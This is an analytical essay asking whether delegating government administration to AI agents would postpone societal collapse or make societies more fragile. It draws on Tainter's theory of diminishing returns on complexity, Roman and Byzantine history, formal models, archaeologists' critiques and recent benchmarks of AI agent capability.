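# Would delegating administration to AI agents postpone societal collapse or make societies more fragile?

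## What complexity, collapse and delegation to AI mean

Societal collapse is the rapid and lasting breakdown of a society's institutions, including its government, courts, trade and specialised work such as keeping records and repairing canals. Scholars have blamed collapses on changes in climate, exhausted land and natural disasters. In 1988 the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered an economic explanation instead. He argued that societies deal with problems by adding institutions, rules and specialists, and that these additions can eventually require more labour and other resources than their benefits justify. Much of what they require is administrative labour, which AI systems have begun to take on. If AI reduces the resources administration needs, it might postpone the kind of collapse Tainter described. It might also make a society depend on AI for work people no longer know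 how to do, so that a failure does more damage than it once would have.

### Complexity and its cost

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) uses "complexity" to mean how many different institutions, roles, rules and information flows a society has, and how far their organisation constrains what people do. A state with land registrars, customs officers and three grades of judge is much more complex than a village where everyone farms and an elder settles quarrels.

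The cost of complexity is the labour, energy, money and time that a society needs to create, run and replace its institutions, roles and rules. Tainter notes that before fossil fuels, greater complexity meant that people worked harder. He thinks people dislike complexity for this reason but take it on anyway because it usually works.

A tax office shows how complexity builds up. At first a collector takes each household's word for what it earns. Some households lie, so the office introduces a form. Some people lie on the form, so the office hires inspectors to check it against bank records. The inspectors make mistakes, and a few bully people, so the government sets up an appeals panel, which soon has its own clerks, deadlines and case law. Each step solves a real problem, but it also adds salaries, training and record-keeping. Taxpayers also spend hours filling in forms, and no government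 budget counts that time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the form costs 1 million a year and brings in an extra 20 million. The inspectors cost 5 million and bring in 15 million. The appeals panel costs 4 million and brings in 3 million, because people who trust the office pay a little more readily. The marginal return is the extra benefit a society gets from one more unit spent on complexity, and here it drops from 20 to 3 to 0.75. The office as a whole still spends 10 million and collects 38 million, so you can't tell from the totals that the panel runs at a loss. The panel may well be worth having anyway because it makes the office fairer. Revenue doesn't measure fairness, which is one reason the marginal return of a real government is so hard to measure. Tainter's claim is that a long period of diminishing returns leaves a society vulnerable to collapse.

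Tainter finds three long-run outcomes in the historical record: some societies collapse, some survive by becoming simpler, and some keep growing more complex by finding more energy to sustain it. From here on, simplification means a deliberate cut in complexity that the society survives. For instance, the tax office could replace its form with a flat charge and lay off most of the inspectors.

### Two definitions of collapse

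For Tainter, a society collapses when it loses, within a few decades, a level of social, political or economic complexity that it had long maintained. Middleton (2012) notes in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of archaeological writing on collapse, that Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. Tainter's definition applies to societies of any size, from chiefdoms to empires.

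The geographer Jared Diamond used a broader definition in his 2005 book *Collapse*. As Middleton quotes it, a collapse is a drastic decrease in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. If an epidemic killed a third of a country's people and numbers stayed low for a century, while the ministries, courts and tax offices went on much as before, the country would have collapsed under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's.

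Whether the western Roman Empire collapsed depends on the definition. Its government ceased to exist as a political unit in the fifth century, which is a collapse in Tainter's sense and, because of the political loss, in Diamond's too. A historian who took depopulation as the test would need population estimates, and Middleton warns that these diverge widely for many ancient societies. Middleton also discusses the archaeologist George Cowgill, who would not use the word for an empire that breaks into self-governing pieces, because the pieces may be as complex as they were before. Roman civilisation partly survived, since new rulers in the former provinces adopted some of it and their territories stayed in contact with one another. Some archaeologists doubt that "collapse" is a useful idea at all.

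A definition of collapse close to Tainter's suits a question about administration: a rapid and lasting loss, within a few decades, of an established level of complexity. Population loss may accompany collapse but is not part of the definition. If a fault in an AI system stopped a country's pension payments for a month, people would suffer and the government might change, but this would not be collapse as long as the pension office still existed and worked afterwards. A society can therefore become more fragile, with failures that spread further and last longer, while remaining far from collapse.

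### Degrees of handover

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with little human direction. For example, an agent might open a taxpayer's file, compare it with bank records, write to the taxpayer about a discrepancy and then enter a corrected bill. A chatbot that drafts a letter when a clerk asks for one hardly counts as an agent.

Offices can use AI as an aid, as a checked agent or as an unchecked agent. An officer using AI as an aid might have it summarise a forty-page appeal, then check a few points in the original and decide the case. The officer still does the job every day. A checked agent prepares the whole assessment, and the officer approves it, corrects it or sends it back. An unchecked agent sends the bill and moves the money before anyone has reviewed the assessment, and a person gets involved only if the taxpayer complains.

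Delegation means handing a task to an AI agent so that people no longer do it routinely. The term applies whether or not people check the agent's work, but not when AI only helps people do the task.

An organisation can drift from checked to unchecked delegation without anyone having decided on it. An officer who has to approve 400 assessments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may end up approving whatever arrives. Checking also reduces the time saved. If an assessment takes an hour by hand and twenty minutes to check properly, a checked agent frees at most two-thirds of the officer's time, and a manager who is short of money will soon consider cutting the third spent on checking.

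Delegation also differs from simplification. An office that abolishes a form becomes less complex. If it has an agent process the form instead, the rule, the flow of data and the route of appeal all remain, but running them takes less human labour. Agents could therefore lower the cost of complexity while complexity stays the same or grows. They also add costs, including computing, electricity, supplier contracts and wages for the people who check their work.

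### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known yardstick for AI agents is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less.

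Time horizons have grown fast. On METR's original plot they doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed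 by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off.

Even a horizon of 24 hours would not mean that an agent could do three days of a tax inspector's job. The people METR times start each task without prior context, whereas an inspector knows the files and the local trades. METR's main task suite also consists of well-specified problems that a computer can mark, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a tax office. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

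Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an office considering delegation, this pattern is better than a 50% chance of failure on every case, but only if someone can tell beforehand which cases the agent will get wrong.

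Agents are also weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Administration includes judgments, such as deciding whether illness excuses a late tax return, as well as tasks with checkable answers, such as matching a declared income to a bank record.

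The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page by the AI company Anthropic on the model it released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Well over half of the projects still fall below professional standard, but the share that passes more than doubled from one version of the model to the next. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the same page lists Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon slightly ahead at 53.9%. Fable 5.2 also costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

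It is harder to measure how much work organisations have handed over. A survey of whether firms use AI does not distinguish a firm whose clerk tidies letters with a chatbot from one whose agents pay invoices that no person has read. Some of the more concrete evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

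It would be rash to generalize from that example to government, because software engineers can run a test and find many of their agent's errors within minutes, while a wrongly refused benefit may be discovered only when someone appeals. For a tax or welfare agency, the share of decisions that take effect before any official has read them is a much better measure of delegation than the number of staff with access to an AI tool.

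### Five questions

Whether delegation would postpone collapse or make societies more fragile depends on five narrower questions.

1. Did the cost of complexity bring past societies down? If conquest or drought did the damage, or if the supposed collapses were something milder, then cheaper administration protects against a danger that history does not show.

2. Does AI cut that cost once everything is counted? The obvious worry is rebound: growth in the use of something because it has become cheaper, which offsets some or all of the saving. A tax office that can process forms for almost nothing may start asking for more of them.

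3. Do people lose the skills they hand over? Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a task is handed over. It matters twice, since officials need the skill to check an agent's work and would need it again to replace the agent.

4. Do AI-run systems fail together? Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several systems fail simultaneously because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Tax, pensions and customs might look like separate systems to the public while all three run on one company's model.

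5. Can a society fall back, or recover? A fallback is a tested way to keep an essential service going when its normal system is down. A cupboard full of paper forms does not count until the staff have tried to run the office on them.

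## Tainter's case that societies collapse under the cost of complexity

Complex societies use granaries, armies and officials to cope with bad harvests and hostile neighbours, and they usually succeed. A drought is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse of a society that had survived several earlier droughts. Tainter wanted to know why societies stop being able to handle troubles they used to survive.

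### How the argument runs

*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) starts from four premises. Societies are organisations for solving problems. Their institutions need a constant supply of energy. More complex societies need more resources per person to run. The marginal return on complexity often begins to fall at some point.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Tainter justifies it by saying that people try the easiest solutions first and turn to more demanding ones when those run out. The clearest figures come from farming. In northern Greece, according to a study that Tainter cites, farmers who worked 200 hours a year on a hectare produced about 15 times as much per hour as farmers who worked 2,000. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and kept cleaner barns. The yield per cow rose by half, but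 the milk produced per hour of work fell by 17.5%.

Administration has the added difficulty that its solutions accumulate, as the tax office's inspectors and appeals panel did. Governments seldom reverse tax increases or shrink armies they have built up.

Much of the added complexity only gets people back to where they were. Suppose harvests fail in a district that used to feed itself, and the government organises irrigation to bring the food supply back to 2,000 calories per person a day. People then eat as well as their grandparents did, but they also have to support the irrigation officials. Tainter argues that societies keep adding institutions even after they stop being worthwhile, because new problems keep arising and each new step looks reasonable and manageable when someone proposes it. The people who decide on these steps also tend to get the benefits, while people lower down bear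 most of the burden.

According to Tainter, falling returns on complexity make a society vulnerable in two ways. First, as complexity becomes more expensive, the society spends the reserves it needs for rare, large shocks, such as stored grain, spare farmland or a full treasury, on running costs. The government then has to fight the next invasion out of its ordinary income, and even if it wins, it is weaker when the following one arrives. Large shocks are bound to come eventually, so for Tainter collapse becomes a matter of probability. Second, the society loses support. Farmers and provinces that pay higher taxes for worse roads and weaker defence may decide they would do better alone, or may stop caring whether the state survives.

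Tainter adds that a society can collapse only where no neighbour is strong enough to take it over, since otherwise the neighbour would administer the territory itself. In his view, this is why the Byzantine and Ottoman empires shrank gradually instead of collapsing. It also explains why rival Maya cities fell within a few decades of one another. None of them could cut back on its own without being taken over by a rival, so they kept spending until they were all exhausted.

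### A worked illustration

A hypothetical society shows how a surplus can disappear even though every institution still does some good. Suppose C units of complexity bring a benefit of 10√C, at a cost of 1 per unit. The net benefit is then 10√C − C, and the marginal return, before subtracting the cost, is 5/√C.

| Complexity (C) | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
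| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 81 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

Net benefit peaks at 25 when C is 25, where one more unit of complexity brings in exactly what it costs, and falls to zero when C reaches 100. If an invasion costs 15 to repel, a society at a complexity of 25 has 10 left after paying for it, and a society at 64 has 1 left. At 81, the same invasion leaves the society 6 short, so it must borrow, raise taxes or lose the war.

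The example also exposes a gap in the theory. Marginal returns fall from the first unit, but the society keeps getting richer and safer until C reaches 25. Diminishing returns do harm only once the marginal return drops below the cost. Tainter says the danger begins when marginal returns start to fall, which in this example would be far too early. His conclusion follows only if problems also push societies past the peak and nobody notices in time.

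It would be easy to miss, because the totals still look healthy at 64, as they did for the tax office. On Tainter's own curve, unlike this one, the total benefit eventually falls.

### Evidence from modern societies

Tainter supports the fourth premise mainly with figures from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He does not suggest that the countries they describe were about to collapse, and he acknowledges that a critic could accuse him of cherry-picking his examples.

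The best-known example is American health care. In 1930 the United States spent 3.3% of its gross national product on health, and life expectancy was 59.7 years. In 1982 it spent 10.5%, and life expectancy was 74.5 years. Tainter divides life expectancy by the percentage spent and concludes that the health system's productivity fell by nearly 60%.

This calculation is badly flawed because it credits medicine with every year of life, including the years people would have lived without any doctors. For the index to stay level while the spending share tripled, Americans would have had to live to about 190. Comparing the changes makes more sense. An extra 7.2 percentage points of national product accompanied an extra 14.8 years of life, or about two years per point. We can't tell from that average whether returns were falling without figures for several dates in between. As Tainter notes, some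 of the gain came from better food and sanitation, which would make medicine's own contribution smaller. But life expectancy also leaves out most of the value of treatments that mainly improve quality of life, such as hip replacements.

Tainter's explanation is more convincing than his index. Researchers first dealt with the diseases whose cures were cheap to find. The basic research behind penicillin, for example, cost no more than $20,000. The remaining diseases were harder to cure, and each cure added less to the average lifespan.

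For education, Tainter cites a Soviet study from 1924 in which each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5%, the third by 8%, and the fourth to sixth by 4–5% each. He also uses the economist Fritz Machlup's estimates of American education costs for 1957–58. In the 2006 paper, a year of college costs nearly eleven times as much per person as a year of pre-school learning at home, whose main cost is the income parents give up. In the 1988 book the ratio is below three, mostly because Tainter had not yet allowed for how few young people went to college.

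However, costs alone aren't enough to measure the return on education. Tainter compares the proportion of advanced degrees with spending per student, which leaves out what the graduates went on to do. He also argues that general education must be worth more than specialised training because the training depends on it, but here he confuses the total value of basic education with its marginal return. A surgeon needs to be able to read, but another year of reading lessons wouldn't necessarily be worth more than a year of surgical training.

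The patent figures are stronger evidence. American industry's research staff grew 5.6-fold between 1930 and 1954, while the number of corporate patents rose by only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. Machlup warned that inventors might be patenting a smaller share of their work, especially in military research. Tainter replies that patents per scientist and engineer had been falling since 1900, long before the military research of the Second World War, and that a survey of 50 countries found a similar fall in nearly all of them during the 1970s. That answers much of Machlup's objection, but a patent count still gives minor inventions the same weight as major ones.

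The figures closest to everyday administration come from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1967, its capital ships fell from 542 to 114 and its officers and men from 125,000 to 83,900, while Admiralty officials and clerks rose from 4,366 to 33,574. The writer C. Northcote Parkinson, who collected the numbers, blamed self-serving bureaucrats. Tainter disagrees, because the proportion of administrators also grew in private companies, which have to make a profit. He thinks complex organisations need more people to process information and coordinate the parts. The navy's figures fit that explanation, but a ship of 1967 was far more complicated than one of 1914, and the number of ships is a crude measure of how well a navy defends a country.

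These figures make diminishing returns plausible in several fields, but they don't establish that the returns had fallen below the costs, which the theory requires.

### Tainter's account of Rome

Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC helped raise it to 340 million. Julius Caesar brought back so much gold from Gaul that the value of gold dropped by 36%.

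Conquest produces this kind of windfall only once. Afterwards the conqueror has to garrison and govern the province for centuries out of its annual harvests, and Spain and Macedonia cost more than they brought in. When Augustus ended expansion, the empire kept its army and administration but lost the income that had paid for them. Taxes on farming covered ordinary expenses but could not easily rise in an emergency, and the government rarely borrowed.

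Emperors got around the problem by debasing the coinage. In AD 64, needing money for a war against Parthia and for rebuilding Rome after the Great Fire, Nero reduced the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin. Tainter gives the reduction as 98% to 93% silver in his 2006 paper, but describes Nero's coins as about a tenth base metal in his 1988 book. Either way, the mint could strike more coins from the same silver, and people later paid for the emergency through higher prices. By the reign of Septimius Severus (193–211), according to Tainter, the average silver content was 58%. In the 260s, the coin that had replaced the denarius contained less than 5% silver.

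Marcus Aurelius (reigned 161–180) inherited a surplus of 675 million denarii from his predecessor. Then a plague killed between a quarter and a third of the people in some areas, and Germanic tribes attacked across the northern frontier. The wars used up the whole surplus, and the emperor had to auction palace valuables, raise new taxes and debase the coinage again. The empire survived, but with almost no reserves for the next crisis.

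That crisis lasted from 235 to 284, with at least 27 recognised emperors, twice as many usurpers, and invasions on several frontiers. Diocletian and Constantine restored order by building a larger and more complex state. The army grew from about 300,000 men before the crisis to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian divided the provinces into smaller ones and set up four imperial courts, each with its own officials. The bureaucracy may have doubled during his reign. The government tied farm workers to the land and made sons follow their fathers into essential jobs.

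All of this preserved what the empire already had, at a much higher cost, without adding territory or improving harvests. Farmers bore that cost. Landowning peasants owed about a third of their crops in tax, however bad the year, and whole villages were liable for members who could not pay. Peasants abandoned poorer land or put themselves under the protection of powerful landlords. In one African province, more than a third of the imperial estates lay deserted by 422. With fewer taxpayers the army weakened, invaders took more provinces, and the number of taxpayers fell again. By 476, Germanic troops made up most of the army in Italy, and the government could no longer pay them. That year they deposed the last western emperor.

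Some peasants welcomed the invaders, and many more did nothing to stop them. Tainter also points out that the Germanic kingdoms defended themselves better than the late empire had and cost less to run. He argues that collapse gave their inhabitants a better return on what they paid.

Rome seems to have spent much more on soldiers than on clerks. Tainter estimates that the expanded civil service cost about as much as two or three extra legions, while the army grew by some 350,000 men. Even if administration had cost nothing, the emperor would still have had to feed that army. The cost of Rome's complexity was largely the cost of defence, so cheaper record-keeping would have helped much less than the theory might at first suggest.

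Tainter concedes that he cannot test the theory numerically on ancient societies, because none of them left the records he would need. Instead, he interprets the evidence from Rome, the lowland Maya and the Chaco society of the American Southwest, and historians and archaeologists have to judge his interpretation against others of the same evidence.

### Collapse, simplification or more energy

The eastern half of the empire faced a similar crisis in the seventh century and dealt with it differently. Arab armies had taken Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces, and its remaining subjects could not pay much more tax. The emperor Heraclius had already halved official pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved military pay again and gave soldiers land in exchange for hereditary service. The soldiers now fed themselves, so the state needed less tax and fewer people to collect it.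 The state also merged provincial civil administration into the army.

Tainter considers this kind of systematic simplification very rare. It worked, in that the empire recovered and nearly doubled in size after 840. But cities in Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. The government also simplified only after it could no longer afford anything else. You could reasonably call the seventh century a partial collapse that the state happened to survive, and Tainter's more hopeful label depends largely on the recovery that followed.

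Western Europe took a third path. From the fifteenth century, its states competed in an arms race that gave none of them a lasting advantage. Several armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and Spain's debts rose by 3,000% in the century after 1556. On Tainter's theory, this should have ended badly. The Europeans avoided this by taking resources from overseas and later burning fossil fuels, which supported far more complexity than their own farmland could have. Tainter credits this partly to ingenuity but more to luck, since the new resources had to exist.

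Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that problems usually force societies to become more complex, and that complexity then forces them to find more energy. Many people assume the reverse, that surplus energy comes first and societies then choose to become complex. If Tainter is right, saving energy will not be enough to sustain a society, because it will need energy to solve future problems.

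### Seven ways of coping

In the 2006 paper, Tainter suggests seven strategies for coping with complexity, which a society can combine.

1. Understand how complexity grows. Tainter thinks every long-term effort depends on this, because the damage comes from many small steps that each look harmless.
2. Leave some problems unsolved. The US Congress did so when it stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator whose costs kept rising.
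3. Accept the cost and pay it through higher taxes or prices, until taxpayers rebel or a competitor charges less.
4. Find a subsidy, such as conquered land or fossil fuel.
5. Shift the cost onto other people or into the future. Roman emperors did this by debasing the coinage, and software companies do it when they leave customers to sort out faults.
6. Connect costs with benefits, so that whoever adds a rule also knows what it costs. This is difficult in a hierarchy, where information from the bottom often reaches the top late or distorted.
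7. Change the activity itself. James Watt's steam engine pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper, which made more steam engines worth building.

Tainter expects the second, third and fifth to help only in the short run. He has more hope for the others, but he still concludes that "all solutions to the problem of complexity are temporary", because industrial societies keep generating more complexity. He also says that the right subsidy, though temporary, can support a complex society for centuries. AI agents might turn out to be either a subsidy or a change of the seventh kind.

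### Two formal models

Researchers have since built computer models of the theory. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a society of 400 members joined by random links. All start as labourers who produce energy. A labourer linked to at least one administrator becomes "coordinated" and works more productively, while administrators produce nothing. Total output is R × (U + K^φ), where U is the number of uncoordinated labourers, K is the number of coordinated ones, and φ, which is greater than 1, measures how much coordination helps. With φ at 1.05, 300 coordinated labourers produce as much as 399 uncoordinated ones. R is a random number, usually close to 1, and a low value represents a shock.

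Whenever output per head falls below a set minimum, the society appoints one more administrator, normally the coordinated labourer with the most links. The first administrators coordinate many labourers, and output rises. Later ones add little coordination, but each appointment still takes a worker out of production. Output then falls below the minimum more often, which triggers more appointments, until everyone is an administrator and nothing is produced.

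In the model, a society can avoid collapse in two ways. Its administrators can do more for the people they coordinate (a higher φ), or its members can switch roles at random. Because the society appoints at most one administrator per step, random switching can stop it from filling up with administrators if, when everyone held that role, at least one would return to labour per step on average. In a society of 400, this requires a switching chance of at least 1 in 400. Much lower rates can even hasten collapse, because labourers outnumber administrators early on, so most switches turn labourers into administrators.

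A society can survive in this model and still do badly. In one run, each member had a 2% chance of switching at every step, and the society still existed after 5,000 steps. But just over half its members were administrators, and it produced about half of what it needed. It counts as surviving only because collapse in the model means zero output.

The basic version of the simulation also makes administrators permanent, so its outcome depends heavily on its rules. Schunck and colleagues defend that choice by pointing out that Tainter found few historical societies that reduced their own complexity, and they acknowledge leaving out competition and resource depletion. The simulation is still a useful check on Tainter's logic because it shows that collapse follows if shocks reliably create administrators and nothing removes them, but it doesn't test whether real governments work this way.

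Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, treat resource depletion as central to collapse. Their model has four stocks, or quantities that fill and drain over time: natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. The economy grows by drawing on resources. Part of the economy turns into bureaucracy, which here includes the army, the court and the priesthood, and every stock eventually becomes pollution. Production depends on the sizes of the resource stock and the economy, multiplied by 1 plus the size of the bureaucracy, so bureaucracy modestly increases production.

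If resources don't renew, all the productive stocks in this model rise and then fall, often faster than they rose. As bureaucracy grows, production climbs, levels off and drops, much as it does on Tainter's curve. When bureaucracy later shrinks to a size it had during the period of growth, production is far lower than it was then, because the resources have gone. Cutting bureaucracy late therefore does not bring back the earlier prosperity in this model.

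Bardi and colleagues regard the result as support for Tainter, but it may weaken his theory as much as support it. They get a similar curve from a simpler model with only two stocks, resources and the economy, and no separate bureaucracy. Resource depletion alone can therefore produce the pattern that Tainter attributes to the cost of complexity. They also note that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain, which could be another reason the coinage ran short of silver.

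Better administrators help the society last longer in the network model. But in the stock model, a bureaucracy that did more to raise production would also use up the resources sooner, so it might only bring the decline forward.

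## The archaeologists' objections

The evidence for whether real societies fell in the way Tainter describes comes from ruins, tombs and texts, and a computer model cannot replace it. Many of the scholars who study that evidence think Tainter has misread it. They object that his theory is circular, that he hand-picked his cases, that societies carry on after their states break up, that the supposed collapses were slow and often mild, and that exploitation did more damage than complexity.

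### Whom the critics are attacking

Much of the best-known criticism of "collapse" concerns environmental explanations and has little to do with Tainter. *Questioning Collapse*, a book by fifteen specialists, grew out of a 2006 conference panel that the archaeologist Patricia McAnany organised on the books of Jared Diamond, who had argued that past societies collapsed because they damaged their environments. In its introduction, *Why We Question Collapse*, McAnany and Yoffee (2010) reply that people have usually adapted to crises, and that the end of a whole social order and its people is rare. They cite Tainter as having reached a similar conclusion. Middleton's 2012 review also concentrates on environmental explanations, such as climate change, self-inflicted damage to the land, and natural disasters.

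Tainter is sceptical of most of these explanations too. In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, Tainter (2006) examined the claim that societies had outgrown their resources, and was scathing about several of Diamond's cases. Two of these, Pitcairn and Henderson, are tiny Pacific islands that lacked critical resources, so their inhabitants depended on trade. Tainter remarks that if supplies stopped reaching the International Space Station, historians would not wonder what had happened to the astronauts or draw wider lessons from their fate.

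*Questioning Collapse* therefore mostly agrees with Tainter, even when critics quote it against him. Some of its arguments still apply to his work because they concern any claim that a society collapsed.

### Circular definitions and hand-picked cases

Edmund Leach, a British social anthropologist, attacked Tainter directly in a 1988 review for the London Review of Books. Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity and finds no single outside cause behind every collapse. Leach objected that "complexity" then means whatever combination of factors led to collapse in each case, so the definitions guarantee the conclusion and nothing could count against the theory.

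The definitions are less of a problem than Leach thought. Defining an event doesn't settle what causes it, just as defining death as the end of life doesn't establish that smoking causes it. Tainter's claim would be circular only if "falling marginal returns" just meant "about to collapse". It doesn't, so a society that collapsed while its returns were still rising would be a counterexample. Archaeologists can also recognise complexity without knowing how a society ended. *Theories and Models* (Roman 2023) lists social ranks, specialised occupations, central control and the rule of law among the usual signs of complexity, and some of these leave traces in graves and workshops.

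Marginal returns leave no such traces, so Tainter has to infer them from signs of trouble, such as debased coins and deserted fields. Almost any society that collapsed will show some of these signs, so Leach's charge does weaken the evidence, even though it doesn't hold for the definitions.

The term "complexity" is also too broad. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's essay, points out that Tainter applies it to farming, fuel extraction, research and education as well as to government. The more activities it covers, the easier it is to find one with falling returns.

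Leach also objected to the choice of cases. Tainter's main list has eight ancient societies from the Old World and eight from the Americas. The book has almost nothing on the Aztecs and Incas, and it ignores the later history of China, Japan and Iran. Tainter had also cited Leach's own work on the Kachin, a people of highland Burma, as evidence that political expansion with too little local benefit leads to collapse. Some Kachin communities were hierarchical and others egalitarian. Leach denied that the egalitarian communities were collapsed versions of the hierarchical ones, and noted that most of them were larger.

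Studying only societies that collapsed can't show whether falling returns raised the risk of collapse, because that requires a comparison with societies that survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 out of 20 collapsed societies had falling returns. This would support Tainter if falling returns were less common among the survivors. But if 180 out of 200 surviving societies had them too, the rate would be 90% in both groups, and falling returns would have made no difference to the risk.

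Tainter has since paid more attention to survivors, especially Byzantium, and a few well-understood cases may reveal a mechanism that a large sample would miss. But the survivors also make his theory harder to refute, because a collapse after falling returns fits the theory and Tainter can explain a survival by pointing to simplification, a new source of energy or a strong neighbour. He claims only that societies with falling returns are more vulnerable, and testing that would require a count across many societies.

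In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025), who studies existential risk at Cambridge, uses a much larger dataset that he compiled, covering more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. The states lasted 326 years on average, while empires of over a million square kilometres lasted only 155. The shorter lifespans of large empires fit Tainter's theory, since huge territories are expensive to govern, but rebellious subjects or overambitious generals could also explain them. Lifespans are also a poor guide to collapse, because most of the states ended without collapsing.

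### What exactly collapsed

Middleton and Cowgill want scholars to distinguish a state from the society it governs, and both from the wider culture, or civilisation, they belong to. Middleton argues that only political units collapse. In 373 BC an earthquake and a tsunami destroyed the Greek city-state of Helike, and its neighbours divided up its land. The state no longer existed, but Greek civilisation had not collapsed.

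It is less clear whether the break-up of an empire counts as a collapse. The Akkadian empire, which united much of Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq) in the third millennium BC, broke up into independent states. The region was usually divided into such states, so you could describe the break-up as a return to normal.

Suppose an empire has ten provinces, each with its own courts and tax office, under a single imperial treasury. If the treasury disappeared and the provincial offices carried on, Cowgill would say the empire had fragmented. Tainter could say it had lost a level of organisation, and call that a collapse. They would agree about the facts, but a taxpayer or a pensioner would mainly want to know which offices were still open.

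Archaeologists aren't sure what the political unit was in the Harappan civilisation of the Indus Valley. They don't know whether its cities were states, even though one of them, Mohenjo-daro, may have had 40,000 inhabitants. Leach noticed that Tainter calls Harappa "a highly centralised society" early in his book but describes it as several independent states near the end. Leach suspected that new excavation reports had overturned the older view just as Tainter was finishing the book.

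Some of the long-lived Harappan cities declined around 1900 BC. In the 1950s and 1960s, prominent archaeologists confidently blamed Aryan invaders, an idea that scholars have since discredited. Middleton cites work by the archaeologist Jonathan Kenoyer, who found that more regional traditions followed and that much of the culture continued until about 1300 BC. Tainter could fairly call the decline of city life a loss of complexity, but he can't blame the cost of government without better evidence that the Harappans had a costly one.

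Cultural continuity counts against television programmes about vanished civilisations, but it doesn't by itself contradict Tainter, whose definition of collapse concerns only complexity. Middleton criticises McAnany and Yoffee for appearing to suggest that collapse almost never happens. He thinks that whole societies rarely die, but that rapid political breakdown has happened repeatedly.

### Slow change or sudden loss

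In 2010 a group of archaeologists and historians met in Cambridge to discuss whether the famous collapses had been either sudden or disastrous. One participant, Colin Renfrew, who had co-edited the series in which Tainter's book appeared, told the journalist Andrew Lawler that collapses are "perhaps more apparent than real". Lawler's article in *Science*, *Collapse?*, describes how the participants applied this view to Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state that built the great pyramids.

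The Old Kingdom lost its unity around 2200 BC. Egyptian texts describe famine, civil war and social chaos, and scholars long believed them. Miroslav Barta, an Egyptologist in Prague, thinks the change had begun by the twenty-fifth century BC. Kings were building smaller pyramids, princesses were marrying outside the royal family, and power was moving to the regions. After the unified state ended, Egyptians still imported copper, and local rulers kept some of the old ideas of kingship. Barta suspects that the peasants may not have noticed the change, and insists "there was no collapse". John Baines of Oxford told Lawler that this gradual view was more or less the consensus.

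Harvey Weiss, an archaeologist at Yale, dissented. "It's hard to eat when there is no food," he said. In 1993 Weiss and his colleagues had argued that a severe drought ruined farming in northern Mesopotamia, emptied its cities and brought down the Akkadian empire. They and others linked the same dry period to upheavals in Egypt and the Indus Valley. Weiss thinks colleagues who prefer a mix of social causes are ignoring hard climate data.

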